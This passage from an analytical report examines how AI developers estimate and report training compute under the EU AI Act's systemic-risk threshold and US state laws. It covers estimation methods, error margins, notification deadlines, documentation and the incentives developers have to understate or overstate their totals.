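Sometimes an experiment goes better than expected and the developer builds the product on its weights. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the experiment's compute then counts whatever the run's original purpose, even though the developer could leave it out while the run was only an experiment. If the experiment took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and further training takes 7.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25.

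Only the training that led to the chosen checkpoint should count, although the guidelines don't address this. If the experiment continued to 4 × 10^24 FLOP but the developer used the checkpoint saved at 3 × 10^24, the last 10^24 belongs to a discarded branch. Developers need to log compute for large experiments as they run, because they can't know which checkpoints they will reuse. These records would also help if a regulator questioned whether a run labelled as an experiment really was one.

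### Experiments run by AI agents

The Commission's exclusion assumes that a person learns something from the experiment. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now start training runs, compare the results and choose the settings for the next run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate comes from Anthropic's analysis *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track such allocations.

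A single week at one company is weak evidence about the industry, but AI-driven research could use a lot of compute relative to a final training run. If a developer used 10% of its research and development compute for final training, as OpenAI may have done in 2024, and 12% for AI-driven research, the research would use more compute than the final training.

Suppose AI agents use 3 × 10^24 FLOP on small tuning runs and apply the best settings to a final run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines, read literally, seem to count the tuning runs. These runs improved the model, so the general rule covers them, and the exclusion doesn't apply because no human learnt from them. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The agents' own computation would arguably count as well, but it may be much smaller. An agent model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^23 FLOP to process 500 billion tokens.

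The literal reading would count a tuning run if an agent read the results but not if an engineer did, even though the final model would be identical. It would also count ordinary automated tuning, in which software tries many settings and keeps the best, a practice much older than AI agents. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that the Commission meant to include this. The guidelines' list of exclusions contains only examples, so similar cases could also be excluded.

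The reasons for excluding experiments also apply when an agent, rather than a person, learns from them. A good learning rate can work for many models, and the discarded weights do not become part of the final model. The better reading is therefore that a provider may leave out such tuning runs, but neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this. A provider whose total depends on this reading should ask the AI Office or report the total with and without those runs.

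The answer changes if agents also generate private training data or test the model to choose its next batch of data, because that computation appears to count regardless of who directs it.

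## Combining the estimates, stating the error and notifying

A developer that estimates training compute both from the model's architecture and from its chip records will usually get two different numbers. It has to settle on one figure and judge how far off that figure might be. If the model is near the European threshold for systemic risk, the developer must also decide whether and when to notify the European Commission.

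### How closely the two methods agree

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression gave an R² of 0.897, so one estimate accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other.

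The R² is only weak evidence that the two methods agree closely. The models probably differ in size by several orders of magnitude, and over that range two estimates can correlate strongly even when they often disagree by a factor of two. The standard deviation is more informative. An average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 is hard to produce unless some of the 23 pairs differed by more than a factor of two, which is the maximum difference in an earlier Epoch AI finding that the study cites.

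Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. When the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower, the geometric mean is 18% above the lower one. In their annex, they instead recommend the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum) and do not explain the change.

The geometric and harmonic means usually differ only slightly. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, less than 2% lower. But they fall on opposite sides of the European threshold, so a rule based on averaging would have to specify which mean to use. The European Commission avoided this choice by letting providers use any sufficiently accurate method, and its guidelines do not ask for a second estimate.

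Averaging makes sense when the developer has no reason to trust one estimate more than the other, but often it can find out why they differ. For Llama 3.1 405B, the geometric mean of the 6ND and chip-hour estimates is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as both methods give after corrections for attention and lost time. The mean works here because one estimate was too low and the other too high by similar amounts. If both had been too low, their mean would have been too low.

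### Model H: a tenfold gap in the Commission's own example

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, to show why 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable threshold for general-purpose models. The highest estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on 80GB H100s. The Commission had no utilisation figure, so it assumed 50%.

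Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, because Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B lists the same chip and the same 370,000 hours. The card also gives the exact parameter count (1.23 billion) and a token count of "up to" 9 trillion. Those two numbers are enough for an architecture-based estimate, which the Commission did not make.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based, at 50% utilisation | 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
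| Architecture-based (6ND) | 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 | 6.6 × 10^22 |

The second estimate is a tenth of the first and falls below the 10^23 threshold. It is consistent with the chip-hours only if the chips averaged 5% utilisation instead of 50%. With those chip-hours, the model's training compute exceeds the threshold only if utilisation was above 7.6%.

Several explanations can be ruled out or are too small to account for the tenfold difference between the estimates. Attention adds proportionally more work in small models, but it could multiply the total by ten only if Meta had trained mostly on extremely long inputs. Repeated data would raise the token count, but 6ND reaches 6.5 × 10^23 only at 88 trillion tokens, almost ten passes over the data. The hours may include some fine-tuning, which 6ND misses because the card's token count covers only pre-training, but fine-tuning rarely takes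 more compute than pre-training.

Llama 3.2 3B, the larger model in the same family, offers a better clue. Meta reports that it has 3.21 billion parameters, was trained on the same number of tokens and took 460,000 chip-hours. Its extra 1.98 billion parameters therefore required about 1.1 × 10^23 more operations but only 90,000 more hours, which implies an ordinary 33% utilisation for that extra work. At the same rate, the smaller model's arithmetic would have taken about 56,000 hours, which leaves more than 300,000 hours for something that hardly depends on the model's size.

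The card doesn't explain the gap. Meta trained both models partly on logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which are the raw scores those teacher models gave to possible next tokens. Producing the logits took another 86,000 hours, but the card lists those hours separately, so they don't explain the gap. Loading the logits during training may have left the chips idle at times, because each token can come with thousands of scores. Two models are too few to be sure, but low utilisation is the most likely explanation, and 6ND is probably much closer to the compute used for the model's own training.

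That doesn't prove the model is below the threshold. If the chips producing the logits ran at 40% utilisation, they performed about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Assigning half of that to the smaller model would bring its total to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also made the model by pruning, which is removing parts of a larger model and training what remains. If the larger model was Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, training it took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

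Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train inherited weights counts towards cumulative compute, but it isn't clear that the narrower definition for models without systemic risk includes either the logits or the earlier training. The Commission may have put Model H on the right side of the threshold for the wrong reason. Its case for 10^23 still holds despite the error, because five of the other seven models exceed that figure when their compute is estimated with 6ND.

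A large gap between two estimates is a reason to look for a wrong input before combining them. Averaging would not have exposed the problem here, because the geometric mean (2.1 × 10^23) and the harmonic mean (1.2 × 10^23) are both above the threshold, even though the more credible estimate is below it.

### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission's guidelines require an estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, if a provider reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be between 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.29 × 10^25. If the margin were 30% of the true total, the upper end would be 1.41 × 10^25.

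The word "overall" means that errors in different inputs share one margin. If utilisation is 20% higher than assumed and chip-hours are 10% higher than recorded, the true total is 32% above the estimate, just outside the margin. The guidelines don't specify how to combine independent errors, which may partly cancel out, or how confident a provider must be that the total lies within the margin.

A large error in a small stage may be acceptable. Suppose a developer knows its pre-training compute, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, to within 5%, but its reinforcement learning compute could be double its estimate of 1 × 10^24. It reports 9.0 × 10^24. The true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, 16% more than reported. The estimate comfortably meets the accuracy standard, but the model may still have crossed the threshold.

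By contrast, even if every other input is exact, an estimate that assumes 50% utilisation is within the margin only if true utilisation was between 35% and 65%. Several recent training runs with published utilisation figures were below 35%, so a provider that used the Commission's assumption without measuring could easily fall outside the margin.

According to the guidelines, the margin exists because precise estimates are hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. They tell providers to notify the Commission if "the estimated value" meets the threshold, so a provider does not have to compare the top of its range with 10^25. However, the AI Act's presumption depends on the compute used, and the guidelines cannot change the Act. If better records later showed that a model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 had used 1.2 × 10^25, the provider could argue that its original estimate was reasonable,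 but the systemic-risk duties would still apply.

### The 20% and 5% allowances

The Frontier Model Forum also proposes a tolerance, as do Erben and colleagues, but theirs cover work that a developer knowingly leaves out, whereas the Commission's covers error of any kind. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out minor operations inside the model like adding biases and normalising the numbers passed between layers.

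The JRC study would let a provider declare that all the techniques it has not tracked in detail together make up less than 20% of the total. The regulator could still ask the provider to count any of them. The 20% allowance is large enough to cover whole activities, such as a round of fine-tuning, and a provider would need at least a rough estimate of each one before making the declaration.

| Proposed by | What the tolerance covers | Percentage of | Highest total consistent with a report of 9.9 × 10^24 |
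|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 30% | All error in the estimate | The reported figure | 1.29 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues, 20% | Techniques not tracked in detail | The full total | 1.24 × 10^25 |
| Frontier Model Forum, 5% | Minor operations left out | The full total | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The reasoning behind the 20% is weak. Erben and colleagues rounded up the 18% gap between the geometric mean and the lower estimate in an average pair. That gap reflects measurement error, which can go in either direction, whereas leaving out a technique always lowers the total. They add that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would matter little. That is true well above the threshold, but for any model between 1 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, a 20% omission can put the reported total below it.

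Only the Commission's 30% margin has official standing. The Commission's guidelines contain no separate allowance for small omissions, so the compute a provider leaves out for minor operations has to fit within that margin along with every other error. The Forum's 5% is a sensible working limit on omissions because it leaves most of the margin for uncertainty that the provider can't remove.

### When a provider has to notify

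Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met" (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change this deadline. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, based on the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives two weeks.

The difficult part is deciding when a developer knows. Erben and colleagues set out what developers typically know at six points:

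| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum compute available, approximate model size |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design, compute estimates based on results |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, high-confidence estimate |
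| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of speed and utilisation |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute |

The study recommends notification when the developer commits its chips to the run, because by then the estimate is reliable and most of the compute is still unused. It is inconsistent about how long before training this happens. The table says no more than two weeks, while the summary says one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. If a developer commits its chips three days before training and takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission will hear about the run 11 days after it starts.

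The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start at different points. The Commission tells providers to estimate cumulative compute, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two weeks begin. If not, the provider must keep monitoring. When it approves an upgrade that will take the model past 10^25 FLOP, it should notify within two weeks of that decision, rather than wait for the running total to pass the threshold.

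The guidelines also state that a notification may be due early if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on a single estimated value. If a provider forecasts 9.5 × 10^24 with a plausible range extending to 1.2 × 10^25, the estimate is below the threshold, but the model may well be reasonably likely to cross it. That provider would be safer contacting the AI Office before training.

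A notification has to give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe the method, including any approximations. Two figures imply more precision than the rules require, since the allowed 30% margin around 2.3 × 10^25 runs from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. If a provider fails to notify, the European Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and may fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, not from the date of the designation.

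Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before training each frontier model, companies share the run's expected start and end dates, compute, datasets and capabilities. These figures should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would prompt questions. He acknowledges that dates and compute can reveal costs and release plans to competitors, and proposes giving the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as governments. The burden should be small, since a company planning such a run already has the information.

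### The technical documentation

A provider with nothing to notify may still need a compute figure for its technical documentation. Annex XI of the AI Act requires the documentation to include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute records, but the energy figure is then not an independent check on the compute.

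The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these requirements into a form. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code. The *Model Documentation Form* asks for different levels of detail depending on who will read it:

| Field | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
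| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Method of estimating compute | Description | Description |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Training data | Size to two significant figures | Size to one significant figure |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |

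Both authorities receive the information only on request, and the form does not direct providers to publish the compute figure or give it to companies that build on the model.

The AI Office could use the form to make a rough 6ND estimate for a dense model, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, because the form asks for total parameters and has no field for active ones. It also has no fields for utilisation, precision or context length. Chip-days need only one significant figure, so an entry of 4 × 10^5 could mean anything from 3.5 × 10^5 to 4.5 × 10^5, a possible error of about 12%. A provider that wants the AI Office to reproduce its total must include the missing inputs in the description of its method.

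The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update their documentation when the model changes, keep earlier versions until ten years after the model enters the market, and protect the records from unintended changes. It does not require them to keep the underlying training logs, but a compute figure is difficult to defend years later without those logs.

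### What American law requires

No American rule described so far requires a developer to disclose its compute total. California's deployment report reveals at most that the developer considers its model to have used more than 10^26 operations. Neither California's law nor New York's sets an error margin or prescribes a method for estimating compute.

A developer near 10^26 operations should keep its calculation, because both statutes also cover developers that intend to exceed the threshold. A forecast dated before training may be the best evidence of what the developer knew and when.

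### A checklist for the file

A developer whose model is anywhere near a threshold should be able to produce:

- the counting rule it applied, and a list of doubtful activities it left out, with an approximate FLOP figure for each
- for each training stage, the active parameters, tokens processed, context lengths and formula used
- for each stage, the type and number of chips, hours, precision, peak speed and measured utilisation, with a note on whether these include recomputation and idle time
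- both totals, with an explanation of any large gap between them
- the reported figure with a low and a high value, and the input that contributes most to the uncertainty
- the forecast made before the large pre-training run, and the date on which the company committed its chips
- a running total that includes upgrades after release
- the logs and invoices behind these figures, and every earlier version of the documentation

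## How far a reported total can fall below the compute used

A developer can keep every record on that checklist and still report a total several times smaller than the number of operations its chips performed. Most of the difference comes from the counting rules, which deliberately exclude whole activities. Measurement error, judgements that favour a low figure and, at worst, false reporting can widen the gap.

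### One model under each rule

A hypothetical language model has 50 billion active parameters. Its developer pre-trains it on 20 trillion tokens and recomputes all activations to save memory. Some of the training text comes from a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, which the same developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens, which the developer keeps private. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates another 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. The developer also trains a small reward model and runs experiments that take as much compute as pre-training.

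The table gives all amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP. A dash means the rule does not count that activity. The reward model is so small that the compute needed to run it is negligible.

| Activity | Calculation | Compute used | EU guidelines | JRC proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 1 × 10^12 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
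| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 2 × 50 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Teacher's private text | 2 × 100 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Teacher's own training | 6 × 100 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 | 12.0 | – | – | – |
| Recomputation | 2 × 50 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| Training the reward model | Assumed | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Experiments | Assumed | 6.0 | – | – | – |
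| Total | | 27.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.8 |

The chips performed 2.8 × 10^25 operations for this project. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer reports 7.8 × 10^24, or 28% of them, and the model stays below the threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would also leave out the teacher's text, because other developers could reuse it. They allow up to 20% of the total for techniques that a provider has not tracked in detail, which is enough to cover all the reinforcement learning here, so the developer could report as little as 6.0 × 10^24.

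The Forum's range depends on whether rollouts count as training. It leaves out synthetic data, on the assumption that the brief excludes it by not mentioning it. Casper and colleagues would count everything in the table except work done only for safety, which would put the model's total at nearly three times the European threshold. The highest total is 4.4 times the lowest, although the measurements are not in dispute.

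Adding the permitted 30% error to the European figure of 7.8 × 10^24 gives 1.01 × 10^25, so a provider could estimate properly, have nothing to notify and still have crossed the 10^25 threshold. The total would also reach 10^25 if the developer changed its plans and did 3.8 times as much reinforcement learning in the same proportions, increasing that stage from 0.8 to 3.0 × 10^24, or generated another 11 trillion tokens with the teacher.

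The largest omission is the teacher's training, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This puts the teacher above the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission of it if they offer it on the EU market. The developer would still have no systemic-risk duties for the student, even if the student could do most of what the teacher can.

### Four kinds of gap

The table separates omissions that the rules allow from errors, strategic choices and lies. For permitted omissions, the factor is all the compute used divided by the total counted under the EU guidelines. For the others, it is the total counted under the guidelines divided by the figure the developer reports.

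| Kind of gap | Invented model | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the rules permit | 3.6 | From just over 1 to 30 or more |
| Honest uncertainty | Up to 1.3 | About 2 if a main input is wrong |
| Choices made to lower the figure | Up to 1.7 | About 3 |
| False reporting | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

#### Omissions the rules permit

In the invented project, the teacher's training accounts for 60% of the compute that the guidelines leave out, experiments for 30% and recomputation for 10%. Another developer, with no teacher, plenty of memory and little need for experiments, could report nearly all the compute its chips performed. Final training took less than 4% of the chip-hours used to develop the speech model Moshi. If chip utilization was the same throughout, the whole project took at least 25 times as much compute as the final run. Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute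 as training its teacher, so training both took about 34 times as much as training DistilBERT alone.

A developer that leaves this compute out breaks no rule and has nothing to conceal. The size of the gap matters more to anyone who uses a reported total to measure the effort behind a model.

It is unclear whether some work counts toward the total. Epoch AI notes that developers use models to judge, filter and augment training data, and that Moonshot AI had models generate entire practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. Suppose the invented developer has a filter model read 100 trillion tokens of web text to select its pre-training data. A filter with 1 billion active parameters would use 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One with 10 billion would use 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the European total to 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that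 contributes to capabilities, so it seems to include filtering, but none of the examples in the guidelines mentions it.

#### Honest uncertainty

An estimate within the Commission's margin can be too low by a factor of at most 1.3. Honest errors are sometimes larger. In the comparison by Erben and colleagues, the two estimation methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Pairing a utilisation figure with the wrong peak speed can halve or double a total.

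In principle, such errors should raise a total about as often as they lower it. The Commission's figure for Model H, for example, was probably far too high. But developers may not check both kinds of error with equal care. A developer whose first estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 has good reason to look for idle hours and double-counted tokens, while one whose first estimate is 9 × 10^24 may stop there. Even if every correction the first developer makes is right, the totals reported near a threshold would still be too low on average.

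#### Choices made to lower the figure

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to adopt designs that comply technically while "circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". Casper and colleagues make a similar point about narrow counting standards. Developers also have ordinary commercial or technical reasons for most of these choices, so intent is hard to establish.

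The reported total depends partly on how developers label their compute. The Commission counts discarded samples of synthetic data but not failed experiments in generating it. If the invented developer kept 2 trillion of the teacher's 5 trillion tokens and described the other 3 trillion as a failed experiment, the total would fall by 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for safety work, which would raise the same problem if lawmakers adopted it. They acknowledge that developers might present ordinary improvements as safety work ("safetywashing"), and would require an auditable justification for each exempt activity.

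Assumptions about utilisation leave less room to understate the total. Suppose the chip records are consistent with utilisation of 35% to 45%, and 40% is the best estimate. Using 35% would lower a hardware-based total from 7.8 to 6.8 × 10^24, still well above 6.0 × 10^24, the lowest figure the margin allows. However, the guidelines call for an estimate that is accurate in the provider's "best judgement", so a provider that knowingly picks the bottom of its range does not comply, even if the figure is within the margin.

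Publishing the teacher's text would reduce the European total by 1.0 × 10^24, because the guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data. It would also give the developer's competitors 5 trillion tokens from a strong model. That would probably deter most companies, though less so those that already planned to release the data.

Companies can also divide the work. Casper and colleagues describe separate legal entities passing a partly trained model between them by releasing its weights openly, and propose treating formal partners as a single developer. The European guidelines already address much of this by counting the compute behind any weights that a provider starts from and treating later development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. A truly independent company can still benefit from the one-third allowance for modifiers. If such a company did all the reinforcement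 learning on the invented model, it would add 0.8 × 10^24, too little to become a provider, and the original developer would report 7.0 × 10^24.

Spreading the work over time does little to lower the reported total, because both the Commission and the California statute add later modifications by the same developer to the earlier total.

These effects add up. If the developer published the teacher's text and an independent company did the reinforcement learning, the total would be 6.0 × 10^24. An estimate at the bottom of the margin would lower it to 4.6 × 10^24, which is 1.7 times lower than the original 7.8 × 10^24 and about a sixth of the compute used in the whole project. The total can fall further when a model's training depends heavily on another model's output. In the earlier example of a small student learning from a large teacher's soft labels, the total was 3.2 times higher if the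 labelling counted.

Casper and colleagues suggest a second, independent threshold based on cost. A developer could stay below a compute threshold by paying people to write text instead of generating it with a model, but the added expense would bring it closer to the cost threshold. Invoices are also easier to audit than operations, particularly when the developer bought services from another company. The cost test that New York's legislators dropped would instead have narrowed the law's coverage, because a model had to exceed both the compute and cost figures before the law applied.

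#### False reporting

If a developer is willing to lie, how far it can understate its compute depends on what others will believe, not on the accounting. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores reveal training compute and found that its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An understatement by a factor of two could therefore pass as ordinary disagreement with outsiders, but a developer that understated its compute by a factor of fifty would have to explain how its model came to be so good.

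### Reasons to report low and reasons not to

The most obvious reason to report a low total is to avoid the cost of the systemic-risk duties. If David Sacks is right that such costs burden small companies more than rich laboratories, the incentive is strongest for companies whose largest models barely qualify. A modest understatement would be enough to put those models below the threshold.

Reporting a low total can help a provider even if the total is above the threshold. The provider may seek an exemption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25 when it assesses that argument. A provider reporting 1.2 × 10^25 is therefore in a better position than one reporting 5 × 10^25. But the Commission can withdraw an exemption if it learns that the exemption relied on "substantially incomplete,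 incorrect or misleading information".

For any company with an annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of annual turnover.

Providers also have a reason to report honestly because of when their duties begin. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the provider's systemic-risk duties start when it learns of the decision. A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold may already have been in breach for months by the time it learns of such a decision. The Commission's power to designate models also means that a provider gains less from reporting a low total, at least if its model is conspicuously capable.

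Large developers have less to gain from reporting a low total. A company that already has one model above the threshold has set up its evaluations, incident reporting and security, so another model adds much less work than the first did. Most of the relevant providers have also signed the EU's code of practice.

California's rules give developers weaker incentives both to falsify a compute total and to calculate it correctly. No total is published, so there is no official figure to falsify, and a developer can conclude that its model is below 10^26 and publish nothing. If that conclusion is wrong, only large developers can be fined, and the fine is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue per violation.

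Some developers have reasons to report high totals. A cautious provider may round up doubtful items because failing to notify has worse consequences than notifying unnecessarily. Companies may also want to show investors and customers how much computing power they have. Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 partly on public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Customers that modify a model may also prefer a high figure for the original model, because they become providers only when they use a third of its training compute.

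But a low number can be just as useful for marketing. DeepSeek-V3 drew attention partly because of its $6 million budget, and Inflection advertised that one of its models needed only 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers can make such efficiency claims without any thought of regulation.

### Documented cases

No regulator appears to have publicly disputed a developer's compute total under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53. This is weak evidence that reported totals are accurate, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and California receives no totals to dispute. The AI Office may also be asking questions in private. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that the office's first information requests assumed that companies had checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received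 additional questions, so the office evidently has a working list of who they are.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

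Most of these models are therefore below California's threshold by Anthropic's own count. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone could miss capable models, and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic probably didn't disclose this to avoid regulation, since it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. IT之家 also reports that he acknowledged that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

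It is less clear what the statement counts. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, but this leaves open whether it includes synthetic data. Suppose one of the models took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and post-training, including rollouts. If its other compute were in the same proportions as the invented model's, adding the compute used to generate a teacher's text would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26, just above California's threshold, and adding everything else would bring it to 3.7 × 10^26. California's definition does not make clear whether the teacher's text counts.

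The same discussion shows how far off an informed outsider's estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He based this partly on what the models cost to run, and assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the announcement, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The 6ND formula then gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of his original estimate. To reconcile the smaller model with the same prices, he had to assume that the chips ran less efficiently than he had thought. Nesov adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26 FLOP, which he thinks they do.

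EconoTimes associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP. That figure is at least ten times too high for most of the 2026 Claude models. Frontier developers may therefore be much closer to California's threshold than the public debate has assumed.

An older disagreement concerns Inflection-2.5, which Inflection said took 40% as much compute to train as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Inflection's claim implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection had reported that much for the previous version and the new one scored higher on a range of benchmarks. This argument is not conclusive, since better data or methods could also explain the higher scores. Epoch AI's figure is only 19% higher than the one Inflection's claim implies, and the question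 had no legal consequences at the time, but a regulator could face the same disagreement today about a model of that size.

### How many models are close to a threshold

Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, last revised around the middle of 2025, contains 33 models. It gives a numerical estimate for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
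| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Nineteen of the 25 were estimated at less than four times the European threshold. If the estimates are correct, a developer could have reported any of the nine smallest as at or below the threshold by halving its figure. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that were probably below 10^25 but that it could not confidently rule out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold the parameter counts and dataset sizes that such estimates rely on.

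The numbers have probably grown a good deal since then, as Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 in 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 from two to between 45 and 148. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes.

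Epoch AI's central forecast extrapolates a trend in which the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. If other developers' 2026 models resemble Anthropic's, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may be closer to 10 than to 30. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones, so they probably undercount models near 10^25 FLOP more than models near 10^26.

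Kumar and Manning's method allows a rough estimate of how many models an understatement could affect. They found that models ten times as large, measured by training compute, have together received about ten times as much compute. Each tenfold range of model sizes must therefore contain a similar number of models. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year in the range just below the largest training run. Applying 15 a year to the range from 10^25 to 10^26, and spreading those models evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives:

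| Range of true totals | New models a year | Understatement that could hide them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.3 × 10^25 | About 2 | An error within the Commission's margin |
| 1 to 1.7 × 10^25 | 3 or 4 | The invented developer's combined choices |
| 1 to 3 × 10^25 | About 7 | Choices in a project that relies on another model's output |

Few of these developers would understate their totals, and the Commission could still designate a model that stayed below the threshold. But the database is biased towards notable models, so the true numbers are probably higher. By this estimate, there would be a handful of doubtful cases a year, few enough for the AI Office to examine individually.

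Accounting choices cannot hide a model that is far above the threshold. If the total under the Commission's rule is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold, an estimate at the bottom of the margin would still be 3.8 × 10^26. Choices that lowered the total by a factor of three would leave 1.7 × 10^26, which is still above California's higher threshold. The developer could report less than 10^25 only by leaving out more than 98% of the countable operations, which would make the report false.

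The result is similar if 5 × 10^26 instead covers a whole project, including everything the Commission excludes. At Moshi's ratio of experiments to final training, the countable total would be about 2 × 10^25. If nearly all the compute went into a teacher, as with DistilBERT, the student's total would be about 1.5 × 10^25, and the teacher would be far above the threshold. A more extreme project could bring the released model's total below 10^25, but that model's own training would then actually have used little compute.

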